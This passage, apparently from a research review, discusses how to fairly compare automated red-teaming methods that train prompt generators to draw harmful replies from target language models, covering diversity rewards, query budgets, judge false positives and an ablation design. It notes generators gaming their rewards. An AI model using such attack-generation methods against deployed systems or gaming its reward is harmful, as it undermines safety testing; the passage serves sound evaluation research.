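| Information objective | Response | No gain | Rewarded |

The information objective is the only one of these methods that does not reward a new wording with the same effect. It is also the only one without a built-in reward for finding failures, so the tester has to add one. Even then, the generator can earn the two rewards from separate parts of a response, as in the earlier example of copying requests attached to a single attack.

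None of the experiments in this section included a generator trained on the mutual information between prompts and the target's responses. Chen and colleagues' ablation did not test this objective, because their information term linked instructions to the generator's own output.

### A fair test

A direct comparison would give every method the same target, starting model, example prompts and number of queries, including those used to calculate rewards. With 50,000 queries, a method that uses one response per prompt can try 50,000 prompts, but one that counts labels over 50 responses per prompt can try only 1,000. If the mutual-information method uses the target's likelihoods, it has access that the others lack, so the tester should also run a version that uses only the target's text output.

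Success and diversity should be measured together, as the number of distinct failures found within the budget. Separate averages can mislead, because a generator can score well on diversity without finding any failures. In one of Lee and colleagues' ablations, the novelty-trained generator had an average embedding distance of 0.85 but no successes, while the GFlowNet had a distance of 0.68 and a success rate of 62.7%. Ding and colleagues come closer to a combined measure by adding up the diversity scores of successful prompts and dividing by the number of attempts. But many moderately different attacks on one weakness can still add up to a high total.

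To count the kinds of failure each method finds, the tester could pool the failures from all the methods, hide which method produced each one, and have people or an independent model group them by what the target did wrong. No method should have trained on that judge or on the same categories. The tester should also report the count at several budgets, because the comparison can change as the budget grows. Suppose one generator finds ten kinds of failure equally often, while another finds one kind 90% of the time and 99 other kinds equally often in the remaining 10%. After 100 failures, each has found about ten kinds. After 1,000, the first still has ten and the second has about 64.

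The failures also have to be real. Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat. In one published example, the generator produced a question about the most important thing a child can do for a parent, and the target's reply was that the question was not factually coherent. The classifier gave this reply an 85% probability of being toxic, though it reads like a clumsy refusal. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge and found no successes for the same kind of generator against the same target, but other differences in training could have contributed to this result.

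Even a small error rate matters in a large search. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 50,000 queries produce about 500 false failures, and these may look very diverse. *DiveR-CT* rescored its prompts with a second classifier not used in training, and the success rate fell most for the generator trained only to maximise the first classifier's score. A tester could also resend each apparently successful prompt and have people read a sample of the replies. Running the search on a target with deliberately planted weaknesses would also help, because the tester would know how many there were to find.

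The ablation should change only the diversity term:

| Reward | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Success | How many kinds of failure a generator finds with no diversity term |
| Success and novelty | What comparing prompts adds |
| Success and information | What comparing responses adds |
| Success, novelty and information | Whether the two terms find different failures |
| Success and shuffled information | Whether any gain comes from noise in the reward |
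| Information | How many failures turn up without a success reward |

In the fifth row, the tester would calculate the information rewards as usual but assign them to the wrong prompts. If the generator did just as well with these rewards, the gain could not have come from rewarding the prompts that had distinctive responses.

The weights need equal care, because a fixed weight could make one term look worse than it is. In *DiveR-CT*'s experiments, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply on harder targets with the default weights. All the versions with a success reward could instead use *DiveR-CT*'s adaptive constraint, set to the same threshold. Each version also needs several runs. Over three runs, Beutel and colleagues' curiosity baseline had a success rate of 69% with a reported spread of 42 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences between methods in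 their table.
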